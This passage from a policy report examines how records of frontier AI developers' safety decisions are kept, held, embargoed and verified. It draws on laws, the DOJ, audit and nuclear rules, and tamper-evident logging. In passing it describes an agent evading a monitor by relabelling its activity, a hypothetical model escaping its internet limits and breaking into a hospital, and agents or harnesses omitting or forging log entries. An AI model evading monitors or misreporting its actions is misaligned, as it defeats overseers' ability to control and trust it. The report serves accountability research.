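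The Act may also cover some unreleased models that companies use to build their products. Its introduction exempts a company's own model if it is used purely internally, the use is not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are not affected. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot might not meet the second condition. A court would have to decide how far this reasoning applies, because the introduction helps judges interpret the Act but does not create duties of its own.

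### The Justice Department's memorandum

On 3 December 2026, the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, issued a nine-page memorandum on how federal prosecutors should judge companies that develop or use AI. According to the memorandum, it "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular "recordkeeping procedure" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

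Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme, its system for preventing and detecting misconduct, when deciding whether to bring charges. Blanche now wants them to ask whether the company has records that "permit a reliable account" of what people told the AI to do, what they decided and were warned about, and what they and the AI then did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the suggested questions include whether independent staff could piece together an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

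The Department of Justice (2026) says the guidance covers companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the federal government's official term for AI since September. Prosecutors could therefore ask about a model that a company has never released. They could also ask about warnings, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to keep.

According to the memorandum, unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors have to show that the people responsible had the state of mind the crime requires, such as knowing participation or, for some crimes, wilful blindness. In a case like the July incident, they would therefore want to know who had read the 27 June alert before the restart on 7 July. A record of who had seen the alert could also protect an executive who hadn't.

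Robinson also discusses zero data retention, an arrangement in which the company that runs an AI model does not store customers' prompts or the model's answers. Prosecutors should ask whether choosing this arrangement was reasonable given the risks, and whether the customer kept other evidence. A firm that uses such an arrangement and lets an AI agent sign contracts would need its own log of what the agent did.

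The memorandum has limited practical effect because prosecutors ask about records only when they are already looking into possible misconduct, and by then it is too late to create missing ones. It also sets no retention period, so a developer can't tell in advance whether keeping chats about safety for ninety days is enough. Still, few companies would want to explain to a prosecutor why they chose to delete those chats.

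### Older rules in finance, auditing and nuclear power

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep some account records for six years and business communications, including internal messages, for three. From 1997, firms that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, they can instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, along with who made it and when.

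If the same rule applied to frontier developers, they would have to keep the engineer's warning and the head of research's reply for at least three years. But the rule does not require anyone to write down their reasons, and people can avoid it by using other channels. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million and admitted that staff, including senior managers, had discussed business on WhatsApp and in personal text messages that the firm had not kept. US regulators have since fined many other firms a total of more than $2 billion for the same thing. A retention rule for AI developers would also need checks for work messages on employees' phones.

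The rules for auditors do more to preserve dissent. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, shredded documents about Enron in 2001 as investigators closed in. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. Under the SEC's rules, auditors of public companies must now keep for seven years papers and messages that contain conclusions, opinions or analysis from an audit. The rules expressly cover material that conflicts with the auditor's final conclusion on a significant matter. If a junior auditor emails a partner that a client's sales figures look wrong, and the partner approves them anyway, the firm has to keep the email.

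The board that oversees auditors now requires them to assemble the audit file within 14 days of releasing the audit report. After that, they may not remove anything from the file, and they must record the date, author and reason for each addition. A developer could apply the same rules to a model's release file without waiting for a law.

Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation. This part of the act already binds frontier developers and their staff, because it applies to everyone. It applies even before an investigation starts, as long as the person acted with one in mind. Martin Elling, the McKinsey partner who deleted files about the firm's opioid work, pleaded guilty to this kind of offence. But an engineer who lets a routine deletion rule run, with no thought of an investigation,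 does not commit this crime.

Nuclear plants keep some records for much longer. Under quality rules that date from 1970, US plant operators must keep enough records to show that work affecting safety was done properly. Each inspection record has to identify the inspector, the result, whether it was acceptable and what was done about any defect. An industry standard that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts treats a record as permanent if it would be of significant value for showing that the plant can run safely, for repairing or changing a part, or for finding the cause of an accident. The operator keeps it for as long as the part is in the plant, which can be sixty years or more. When an operator changes the plant without asking for the commission's approval, it must also write down why it did not need approval. (President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the commission's regulations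 in 2025, so some details may change.)

A similar rule for AI could require developers to keep a model's records for as long as anyone uses the model or a later one built with it. Five years could be too short for a model that helped train many later ones, because those models may have inherited its faults.

The comparison with these industries is imperfect. Nuclear operators need a licence and broker-dealers have to register, so a regulator can stop them from working if their records are bad enough. New York's registration scheme for AI developers gives the state much less power. Auditors also come from outside the company whose accounts they review, while at a frontier developer, employees of a company that wants to release the model make most of the safety decisions.

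### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must keep | How long | Who may demand it | Models used only inside the company? | Deliberations as well as results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years | No one under SB 53 itself; the attorney general by subpoena | Summaries go to the state, with no duty to keep the full assessments | No |
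| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers active in New York | The same | 5 years | No one expressly under the act | The same | No |
| EU AI Act | Companies with general-purpose models on the EU market | Technical documentation; for the most capable models, records of serious incidents | 10 years for the documentation held by EU representatives | AI Office; national authorities for technical documentation | Mostly not | Reasons for key design choices |
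| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Old versions of documentation, safety tests, key risk decisions, incident data | 10 years after a model goes on the market for documentation; 5 years for incidents | AI Office | Mainly as part of the history of a model for the EU market | How and why the company went ahead, but not expressly staff objections |
| Justice Department memorandum | No one | Nothing, but prosecutors ask about instructions, decisions, warnings and AI actions | No period | Federal prosecutors, using existing powers | Yes | Yes |
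| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Account records and business messages | 6 years for some, 3 for others | SEC and industry regulators | Not specific to AI, but covers internal messages | Yes, if staff wrote them down |
| Audit rules | Auditors of public companies | Audit papers and related messages | 7 years | SEC and the audit oversight board | Not specific to AI | Yes, including conflicting views |
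| Ban on destroying records | Everyone | No particular record | No fixed period | Not a right of access | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear quality rules | Plant operators | Evidence of safety work, inspections and changes | Up to the life of the part or the plant's licence | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Not specific to AI, but covers work inside the plant | Reasons for some changes |

### Arguments over wider duties

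Most of the AI laws apply only when a model is released, but some of the most consequential work now happens before then. A developer can use a powerful model for months to write code and train its successors while the law requires it to keep very few records. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures about internal models create a record that outsiders can use to check a company's later claims. They propose that developers disclose, among other things, the share of changes to their training systems that a human expert reviews. A regulator could check that figure only if the company had kept the review logs.

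A general rule would also be fairer to careful companies. Today, a developer that keeps records of frank discussions about risk gives future opponents in court more to quote than a rival that deletes everything after a month. Requiring both to keep the same records would remove that disadvantage.

Cost is the usual objection, especially for smaller firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" for deciding which companies a rule should cover. SB 53's revenue threshold protects small companies, and the cost looks modest for those above it. An archivist and a security engineer, at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier, would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.1% of that revenue. Lawyers' time would add to this, perhaps by several times. But a revenue threshold also excludes a start-up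 with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales, which could train a frontier model for its own research. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its level.

The risk of lawsuits is a more serious objection. New York's act does not let private individuals sue over violations of it, but it leaves their other legal rights alone, so a customer suing over a harmful model could still demand the records. Staff might then write less. Sarbanes-Oxley partly addresses this problem for auditors. It protects material that the audit oversight board collects or prepares during an inspection from use in private lawsuits, but it does not protect the audit firm's own copies. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator read a developer's internal objections without making it easier for opponents in a lawsuit to get them. The developer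 would still worry about what its own files contain, because a court could still order it to hand them over.

Developers also worry about trade secrets and security. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and showing the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. Requiring companies to keep records creates less of these risks than requiring them to publish the records, though someone could still steal them.

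Detailed rules can become outdated, too. The SEC required firms to keep records in storage that nobody could rewrite, and took 25 years to add an alternative. A law that listed today's training logs and file formats would probably become outdated faster. Lawmakers could avoid this by describing what a later reader must be able to find out, much as the Justice Department has done, and letting the company choose the technology.

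The most practical first step would be to restore the duty in New York's original bill to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and extend it to models that a developer uses widely in-house. New York and California could also allow fines for failing to keep records and give a regulator an express right to see those records. For decisions to release a model or use it widely inside the company, they could adopt the rule for auditors that staff must keep written views that conflict with the final conclusion. Large developers already have to assess these risks, so most of the added work would be keeping what their staff have written.

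## Who should hold the records, and when should they be opened?

A developer that keeps its staff's written objections for years can still lose them or refuse to show them to anyone. An outside body could hold a copy, but it would see only what the developer hands over and may not understand it.

### Company archives

A developer has all its records and employs the people who can explain them. But large American companies have often looked after research records badly. Anderson and Butler (2008) studied 15 such companies, including IBM, Ford and Kodak, for the American Institute of Physics report *History of Physicists in Industry*. They interviewed physicists, research managers, archivists and librarians, and concluded that historically valuable research records were "often scattered and lost".

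Only 52% of the interviewees still used paper laboratory notebooks, and one used an electronic notebook. 27% did not know what would become of their records, and 17% expected to take at least some with them. Staff at four companies said email disappeared from the servers after 30 to 90 days. One scientist at a company with a 90-day rule believed it kept email indefinitely.

Eleven of the 15 companies had an archive or had given some records to an outside one. Company archives mostly collected senior executives' papers, so a bench scientist's notes were more likely to survive in the technical library. Archives were also among the first things companies cut when money was short. Texas Instruments built a fairly strong archive in the 1980s and closed it after about ten years.

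The study is old, and frontier developers log far more of their work automatically than those laboratories did, but its findings on habits are probably still relevant. Scientists in the most research-minded laboratories preferred informal communication, such as conversations and phone calls, so they left fewer records. 3M, Corning and Agilent kept better records than most because they had clear rules for record-keeping and enforced them.

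A new owner may not protect records as carefully as the previous one did. Hewlett-Packard (HP) spun off Agilent in 1999, and Keysight split from Agilent in 2014, taking more than 100 boxes of papers that had belonged to William Hewlett and David Packard. In October 2017, a wildfire burned the modular building in Santa Rosa where Keysight kept them. The Press Democrat reported that the permanent buildings on the site had little damage. The archivist who assembled the collection said that HP and Agilent had both kept it in special vaults with foam fire retardant. Keysight used damage-resistant boxes and a sprinkler system, according to Digital Trends. Keysight said it had taken responsible steps and blamed the most destructive firestorm in the state's history.

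The extent of the loss is not entirely clear. ITPro's *Wildfire 'destroys' Hewlett Packard archives* reports HP's statement that the founders' correspondence was intact and that the fire had affected another archive. HP may have meant the correspondence in its own Atlanta archive, since Keysight confirmed the loss of the two collections. A public inventory of both archives would show which letters survive.

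### Mergers, sales and bankruptcy

In an ordinary merger, the surviving company takes over the other's files along with its legal duties. The main danger to those files is neglect. For example, new managers may move everyone to a different chat system and let the old workspace lapse.

A buyer can also purchase only the assets it wants. The buyer of a frontier developer might take the weights and the chips, and leave ten years of email with a shell company that has no staff. Another company might hire a developer's staff without buying the developer, as Microsoft did in March 2024 when it hired most of Inflection's employees and licensed its models. Inflection presumably kept its files, but the people who could explain its decisions now worked for Microsoft.

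If a US company goes into liquidation, a trustee takes control of its property, including its records. The trustee's main job is to raise money for creditors, and the trustee can ask the judge for permission to destroy records that cost more to store than they could be sold for. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that the trustee also controls the company's attorney-client privilege, so the trustee could choose to release legal advice that former executives would rather keep private.

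When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, an independent ombudsman examined what the sale would mean for customers' privacy. No official has a similar duty to look after the records of a company's decisions.

A failed developer may also leave few records to preserve. John Ray, who took over the cryptocurrency exchange FTX when it collapsed in November 2022, told the court that supervisors had approved payments in a chat by replying with emojis. He also described an "absence of lasting records of decision-making", because FTX's founder often used auto-deleting messages and encouraged staff to do the same. Someone winding up a frontier developer that had approved releases by emoji would have the same difficulty.

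While it is still solvent, a developer can guard against this by giving an outside archive a copy of its records and legal title to that copy. A promise to hand over the records after a bankruptcy is much weaker, because a trustee may be able to refuse to carry it out.

### Assessors inside the company

A resident assessor is an outside expert who works in a developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. The assessor found that one monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could escape the monitor by changing a single setting to relabel its activity.

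The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more assessments of this kind. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out what these assessors should be able to see:

- documents such as incident reports, safety cases, agent logs, board minutes and records of decisions to deploy a model
- meetings where staff decide on releases, escalate concerns or respond to incidents
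- messages in internal channels such as Slack

One proposal would give assessors the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would have to share with the assessor.

An assessor with this access could probably reconstruct the decision to bring a release forward by two weeks, including the engineer's warning. It is less clear whether the assessor could keep a copy of the chat thread. Charnock and colleagues list possible contract terms, including limits on taking copies offsite and rules for storing notes, deleting them or leaving them with a third party (escrow), but do not recommend any one arrangement. They suggest that a developer may allow wider access on its premises if assessors can take little away, but warn that too much control over an assessor's notes would damage the assessor's independence.

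Escrow is the best of these options for later accountability. The assessor's notes and copies of the key documents would go to an archive under seal, and neither the developer nor the assessor could destroy them alone. Without a term like this, an assessor could read everything in 2026 and have nothing to show an investigator in 2030.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar access for auditors, including governance records and staff interviews. Only some of the team would see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Boards and executives would receive the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Of the paper's four levels of assurance, only the highest would rule out significant deception by the company, and the paper says nobody can yet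 audit at that level.

Assessors can also change the behavior they are there to observe. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the assessor cannot see. Developers may be reluctant to share board minutes because a court could then order the assessor to produce them.

Banking shows how a resident assessor can fail. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently at the largest ones. In 2010 its examiners at Wells Fargo knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. The agency's own review in 2017 found no evidence that the examiners had made the bank explain the complaints. By then the public knew that the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Working inside a company for years can make an examiner less suspicious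 of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed.

### Regulators

A regulator can demand records that a company would not volunteer, but usually has to keep them confidential. The Federal Reserve published its supervisors' confidential letters to Silicon Valley Bank only seven weeks after the bank failed in March 2023. The letters were part of a review which showed that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings when it failed. The public could then judge both the bank and its supervisors, but too late to prevent the failure.

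Regulators lose records too. The Securities and Exchange Commission has fined financial firms heavily for failing to keep staff's text messages. In 2025 its inspector general reported that the agency's technology staff had wiped Gary Gensler's phone while he was chairman, losing almost a year of his texts. A regulator that held files from every frontier developer would also attract spies. In 2014 hackers took background-check files on 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office.

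### National archives and the presidential records dispute

The Federal Records Act covers US executive branch agencies such as the Department of Commerce. Agencies must adequately document their decisions and essential transactions, and may destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. Officials who send a message about government business from a personal account must copy it to an official account within 20 days. The public can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold trade secrets.

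Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the official records of the president, the vice president and the staff who advise them belong to the public. Presidents had treated their papers as their own for about 200 years, but Congress changed this after a dispute with Richard Nixon over his papers. The National Archives takes custody of the records when a president leaves office. People can start requesting them five years later, but a president can keep some kinds, including confidential advice, closed for up to twelve years.

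On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and that President Trump need not comply with it. The next day the White House told staff that preserving records was voluntary and that they should keep text messages only in narrow circumstances. This account comes from *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) by American Oversight, which is suing over the change with the American Historical Association. On 20 May Judge John Bates found that the two groups would probably win and ordered White House staff to follow the law while the case continues.

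The administration appealed. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reports the administration's arguments that keeping so many records is a burden and could stop advisers from speaking honestly to the president. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked for George W. Bush, told NPR that Congress could probably pass a more careful preservation law, but he objected to parts of this one, including its presumption that records will become public. John Bellinger, another former Bush official, said a written document is often the only record of what a president and a foreign leader told each other.

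The appeals court heard the case on 16 October. *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) describes the judges as pressing the administration hard, and Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that they were looking for some limit on a president's authority over his own work documents. Tough questions don't reliably predict a ruling, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

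The dispute matters for AI because some decisions that look like a developer's own may have begun with a request from an official. Suppose a White House adviser texts the head of a frontier developer asking for a model to be released before a summit, and the developer moves the release forward by two weeks. If the adviser followed the April guidance, the government might have no copy of the text. If an official at the Department of Commerce had made the same request by email, the Federal Records Act would have applied. Developers should log any significant request from an official, with the official's name, the date and the developer's answer, so that an investigator could check the government's account as well as the company's.

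National archives tend to last, but they are slow to release records. A former director of litigation at the US National Archives told Scientific American that people who request government records often wait years for a complete response, and occasionally more than a decade. The US National Archives also focuses on federal records, so a company's internal files would not normally go there. Denmark's national archives have a unit for business records, but Anderson and Butler thought that model was unlikely to work in the United States.

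### Universities, museums and business archives

In the United States, papers that leave a company usually go to a university or museum. Around the time of the 2008 study, Exxon Mobil gave a large collection to the University of Texas at Austin, Kodak gave one to the University of Rochester, and Texas Instruments sent the contents of its closed archive to Southern Methodist University. None of the three gifts included individual scientists' research records, and the universities could preserve only what the companies chose to give them.

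Exxon Mobil and Texas Instruments also paid for much of the organising of their collections. A frontier developer would have to pay for longer, because someone has to guard its files and keep them readable. If this took the two employees assumed earlier, who together cost $500,000 a year, an endowment that paid out 4% a year would need $12.5 million. The developer should pay this at the start, so that it cannot threaten to stop the money when it dislikes what a historian writes.

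Germany has a more durable system. Six regional archives, run by chambers of commerce and industry, collect business records. The one in Cologne dates from 1906. The two that Anderson and Butler visited held mostly the papers of companies that no longer exist, but few research files apart from those of the Bavarian chemical industry. A similar archive for AI, funded by several developers, would depend less on any one of them.

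Universities are more independent than a company's own archive, but they have little experience guarding material that foreign governments want to steal. They can also promise confidentiality they cannot guarantee, as Boston College did with the Belfast tapes.

### Copies of public pages

Outside groups don't need permission to save what developers publish. METR keeps a collection of company safety policies that includes nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from 2026. Readers can compare the versions to see how the company's promises changed. But copies kept by outsiders can become unavailable when someone needs them. In October 2024, a cyberattack took the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine offline for several days.

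Anthropic also publishes a log, *Previous goals* (2026), of safety goals that it has completed, changed or dropped, with the old wording and usually a reason. One goal was to keep the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, in line with the version Anthropic uses in training. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July, it changed this to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the 90 days now seem to start later.

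On 19 October, Anthropic retired the whole goal, 18 days after its target date. It still plans to meet the 90-day deadline. It admits that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing its other reviews missed.

This is unusually candid, but a reader still cannot tell who proposed dropping the check, how large the sample was, or whether anyone on the team disagreed. An investigator would ask about these things first if a later model misbehaved because of something in its training data.

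The log also mentions an internal report on data retention, finished on 29 March 2026, but doesn't describe its findings. Even a mention is useful, because an investigator can then ask for the document by name and date. Public versions are good evidence of what a company promised and when it changed those promises, but seldom of how it decided.

### Comparing the custodians

| Custodian | Access | Independence | Expertise | Security | Survival |
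|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything its staff keep | None | Highest | Usually strong | Depends on owners and budgets |
| Resident assessor or auditor | Potentially very wide, but perhaps no copies | Fair, if the developer does not control pay or notes | High | Strong while the files stay on site | Weak without escrow |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Good, apart from political pressure | Mixed | Mixed, and a tempting target | Good, under records law |
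| National archive | Mostly government files | Fairly good | High on records, low on AI | Good for classified files | Best |
| University, museum or business archive | What the developer gives | Good, if the money comes first | High on records, mixed on AI | Weaker | Good with an endowment |
| Groups that save public pages | Public material only | High | Mixed | Little need | Depends on donations |

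No custodian meets every requirement well, so developers should spread the records among several. The developer would keep the full working set. A university or business archive would hold a sealed copy of the decision records and incident files. Resident assessors would check whether the developer had left anything important out of the archive's copy, and regulators could demand either copy. The archive does not need the model weights, which are the most dangerous thing to store and reveal little about who decided what.

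Two copies in different places would also have protected the Hewlett and Packard papers. The archive could reduce the risk of theft by holding encrypted files while two other organisations each held a copy of the key. A thief would have to break into more than one place, and the files would still be readable if one copy of the key were lost.

### When to open them

The simplest restriction is an embargo, like the Federal Reserve's five-year delay in releasing its transcripts. An embargo is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge the contents, but it delays harmless and dangerous pages by the same amount of time.

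Under staged opening, different readers get access at different times. Assessors might read a file immediately, approved researchers after a few years, and the public later. The Presidential Records Act similarly has five-year and twelve-year limits.

A sealed deposit can also open when a defined event occurs. As a precedent, US banking law requires an inspector general to publish a review of how regulators supervised a bank if the bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount. For a frontier developer, the events could include a bankruptcy filing, a change of owner, a lawsuit by a state, or an accident that kills someone. Each event should be a public fact, so that the archive does not have to judge whether the developer's conduct justifies opening the deposit.

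When an archive redacts part of a document, it should give the reason. Under the Freedom of Information Act, agencies normally mark each deletion with the legal exemption that justifies it. Developers could do the same by writing "trade secret", "security" or "personal data" beside each gap. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed letting developers redact such material from resident assessors' reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues also propose that assessors say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

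### Secrets that expire and secrets that do not

Trade secrets are a good reason for a short embargo. Many of the industrial scientists Anderson and Butler interviewed pointed out that intellectual property becomes obsolete quickly. Even a US patent normally lasts only 20 years. AI methods probably age faster than most, so a five-year embargo would protect nearly all of them. A company that wants longer should have to show that a particular method still has commercial value. Depositing a secret under a confidentiality agreement need not end its legal protection. But a company that shares legal advice with an archive will usually lose legal privilege, so it should leave such advice out and list what it left out.

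Dangerous technical details do not become safe on a fixed schedule. Parts of the Manhattan Project's official history were still classified about 70 years after the war, and instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous for just as long. An expert who does not work for the developer should review passages containing such details every five years. The rest of the document can be opened on time, because readers can learn who was warned about a pathogen without seeing the instructions for making it.

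Whoever deposits the records should first remove material that would compromise users' privacy. In 2003 US energy regulators published more than a million emails collected from Enron, including personal messages and some employees' Social Security numbers. The regulators later withdrew some of the emails, but copies had already spread, and Scientific American notes that researchers still often rely on the collection.

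The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as they need it for their purpose. It makes an exception for archiving in the public interest and for historical research, provided the organisation has safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. The regulation's introduction describes public-interest archives as bodies with a legal duty to keep records, so a developer probably can't qualify just by labelling its own storage an archive. The developer could try to rely on the research exception, but an established archive would usually have a stronger case.

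The GDPR also protects staff. The names of an engineer who wrote a warning and the manager who overruled it are both personal data. Deleting them would make the record useless for accountability. Archives can instead keep the names and restrict who sees them, since the regulation permits longer storage for a good reason and does not apply to people who have died.

### A safety memo deposited in 2026

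Suppose that in December 2026 a safety researcher at a frontier developer writes a four-page memo about a new model. In 3 of 40 tests, the model got around the limits on its internet access. The researcher advises against letting staff use it as a coding agent until someone fixes the problem. The head of research replies that 50 engineers may start using it the following week, with extra monitoring.

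The memo explains exactly how the model escaped, mentions an unpublished training reward that may have encouraged it, and quotes two users' conversations with an earlier model. The developer removes the conversations, adds a short summary in their place, and sends the memo and the reply to a university archive that month. The agreement divides the file like this:

| Part of the file | After one year (2027) | After five years (2031) | After twenty years (2046) |
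|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entry, with the date, subject and reasons for restrictions | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| The advice, the reply and the head of research's name | Board, resident assessors, regulators | Also researchers approved by the archive | Everyone |
| The memo's author | Resident assessors, regulators | Also approved researchers, who may not publish the name without consent | Everyone, unless the author is alive and has a good reason to object |
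| The training reward | Resident assessors, regulators | Also approved researchers, unless the developer shows it is still valuable | Everyone |
| How the model escaped | Assessors and officials cleared for security work | The same people | Anyone, if an expert review finds it safe |
| Users' conversations | No one, as the archive has only the summary | No one | No one |

In 2027 a journalist could learn from the catalogue that someone wrote a memo about the model's internet access, but could not see the advice in it. In 2031 a historian could read the advice and the reply in the archive's reading room, and compare them with memos about other models. The archive would choose which researchers to admit, because a developer with that power could turn away critical ones.

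The records could be opened earlier if something went wrong. Suppose that in 2029 an agent based on this model breaks into a hospital's computers and a state sues the developer. The lawsuit is one of the agreed events, so the archive immediately gives the state's investigators the memo and the reply. Six months later it publishes both, leaving out the author's name, the training reward and the escape method. Readers can then see, 17 years before the embargo was due to end, that the head of research received a specific warning and allowed the model's use anyway.

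The archive should tell the researcher at the outset that a court could order the memo's release before any of these dates. A developer might therefore prefer not to deposit the memo, but withholding it would do little to protect the developer from a lawsuit, because the developer would probably have its own copy, which the same court could demand. Withholding it would mainly make it easier for the memo to disappear before anyone sued.

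## How can a later reader tell that a record is complete and unaltered?

Suppose a historian in 2031 reads the safety memo deposited in the archive in 2026. According to the memo, a new model got around the limits on its internet access in 3 of 40 tests. Someone may have edited the file, perhaps to change 13 to 3. A second memo with a stronger warning may be missing. Or the researcher may have miscounted. Cryptography can show whether the file has changed, as long as someone outside the company kept a short code computed from the file in 2026. It helps somewhat in finding missing records, but is almost no help in finding records that were wrong when they were written.

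### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same hash. If the archive recorded the memo's hash in 2026, the historian can calculate it again in 2031. If the two hashes match, the text has not changed.

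A company that keeps the hashes itself could replace both a memo and its hash. A hash chain makes this harder. Suppose a log holds the memo, the head of research's reply, an order to switch on extra monitoring, and the first alert. The software calculates each hash after the first from the entry and the previous hash. Editing the memo then changes all four hashes, so anyone who kept the original last hash can detect the edit. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, recommended chains for laboratory notebooks because a chain fixes the order of the entries as well as their dates. In a decision record, the order shows whether the warning came before the approval.

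*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in short logs of AI agents' activity. The hash chain exposed every attempt, but the simulated attacker did not have the secret key used to compute the hashes. A company has the key to its own log, so it can change an entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar log, acknowledges that only a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would expose a complete rewrite.

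Checking one entry in a long chain can mean recalculating thousands of others. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. For the four entries in the log:

left = hash of (memo's hash, reply's hash)

right = hash of (order's hash, alert's hash)

root = hash of (left, right)

The company publishes only the root. To prove that the reply belongs to the set without revealing the other three records, it gives the historian the reply, the memo's hash and the value of "right". The historian hashes the reply, combines the result with the memo's hash to get "left", combines that with "right", and compares the answer with the published root.

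This proof needs two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the set adds one more. A million is about 2 to the power of 20, so proving that one record belongs to a set of a million takes about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, where a plain chain might have needed 800 megabytes. *Right to History* (2026) points to Certificate Transparency, a widely used system that keeps billions of the certificates that identify websites in public logs of this kind.

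Crosby and Wallach also warn that the keeper of a log can show different histories to different auditors, and can safely tamper with any entry it knows nobody will check. Auditors therefore have to compare the roots they receive and ask for proof that each new root extends the previous one. Printing the root in a newspaper gives everyone the same version. Surety has used chained hashes since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Surety's *Our Technology* says the company combines its customers' hashes in a tree and publishes a summary hash in the New York Times every week. To backdate a document, someone would have to alter the copies of the newspaper in libraries.

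Hash functions can fail. In 1992 Bayer and colleagues cited MD4 as an apparently secure hash function, and a cryptographer broke it a few years later. Bayer and colleagues had proposed renewing a time-stamp with a stronger function before the old one fails. The new stamp has to cover both the document and its old stamp. Otherwise, someone who can produce matching hashes could substitute a different document. For a memo sealed until 2046, the archive needs to assign someone to renew the time-stamp.

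### Publishing a hash of a secret memo

A developer can use a hash to let later readers check that a memo hasn't changed, without revealing the memo now. It adds a long random number to the memo, hashes the two together, and publishes the hash with the date. When it later releases the memo and the number, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Without the random number, a competitor who suspected that the memo was one of a few hundred standard forms could hash each form until one matched.

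The published hash proves that the memo existed by that date, but the memo could be much older, so a developer could present last year's risk assessment as a new one. Bayer and colleagues explain that to prove a document was written after a certain moment, it must contain something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

A developer could also write two memos, one calling the model safe and one calling it dangerous, publish both hashes, and later reveal whichever memo looks better in hindsight. This would be harder if the developer numbered the hashes, published only one for each decision, and promised to reveal every memo by a fixed date, because everyone could see which memos it had withheld. But the numbering would not expose a memo that the developer never hashed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for sealing agents' logs, explicitly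 excludes completeness from its goals, since the system protects only the events that reach it. An archive that receives the memos themselves is more likely to notice that two contradict each other.

### Records from a second source

Auditors distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log cannot establish its own completeness. Suppose an agent sends two emails with permission and a third without, and logs only the first two. Its log is identical to that of an agent that sent only those two, so no test of the log can tell the two agents apart. Signatures and hash chains don't reveal the omission, because they cover only what is in the log.

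A second record, kept by different people, can reveal that entries are missing from the first. In a case Zhao invented, an agent's signed log lists three external emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway, which other staff run, lists four. A single email that clearly lacked permission would disprove a claim that a person approves every email. Proving the claim is harder because it requires a record that no email could have bypassed.

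*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and record what the agents do. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The researchers then made one harness omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in 14 others. The harness's hash chain verified all 28 records because it had been computed from the false versions. A separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model exposed all 28. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

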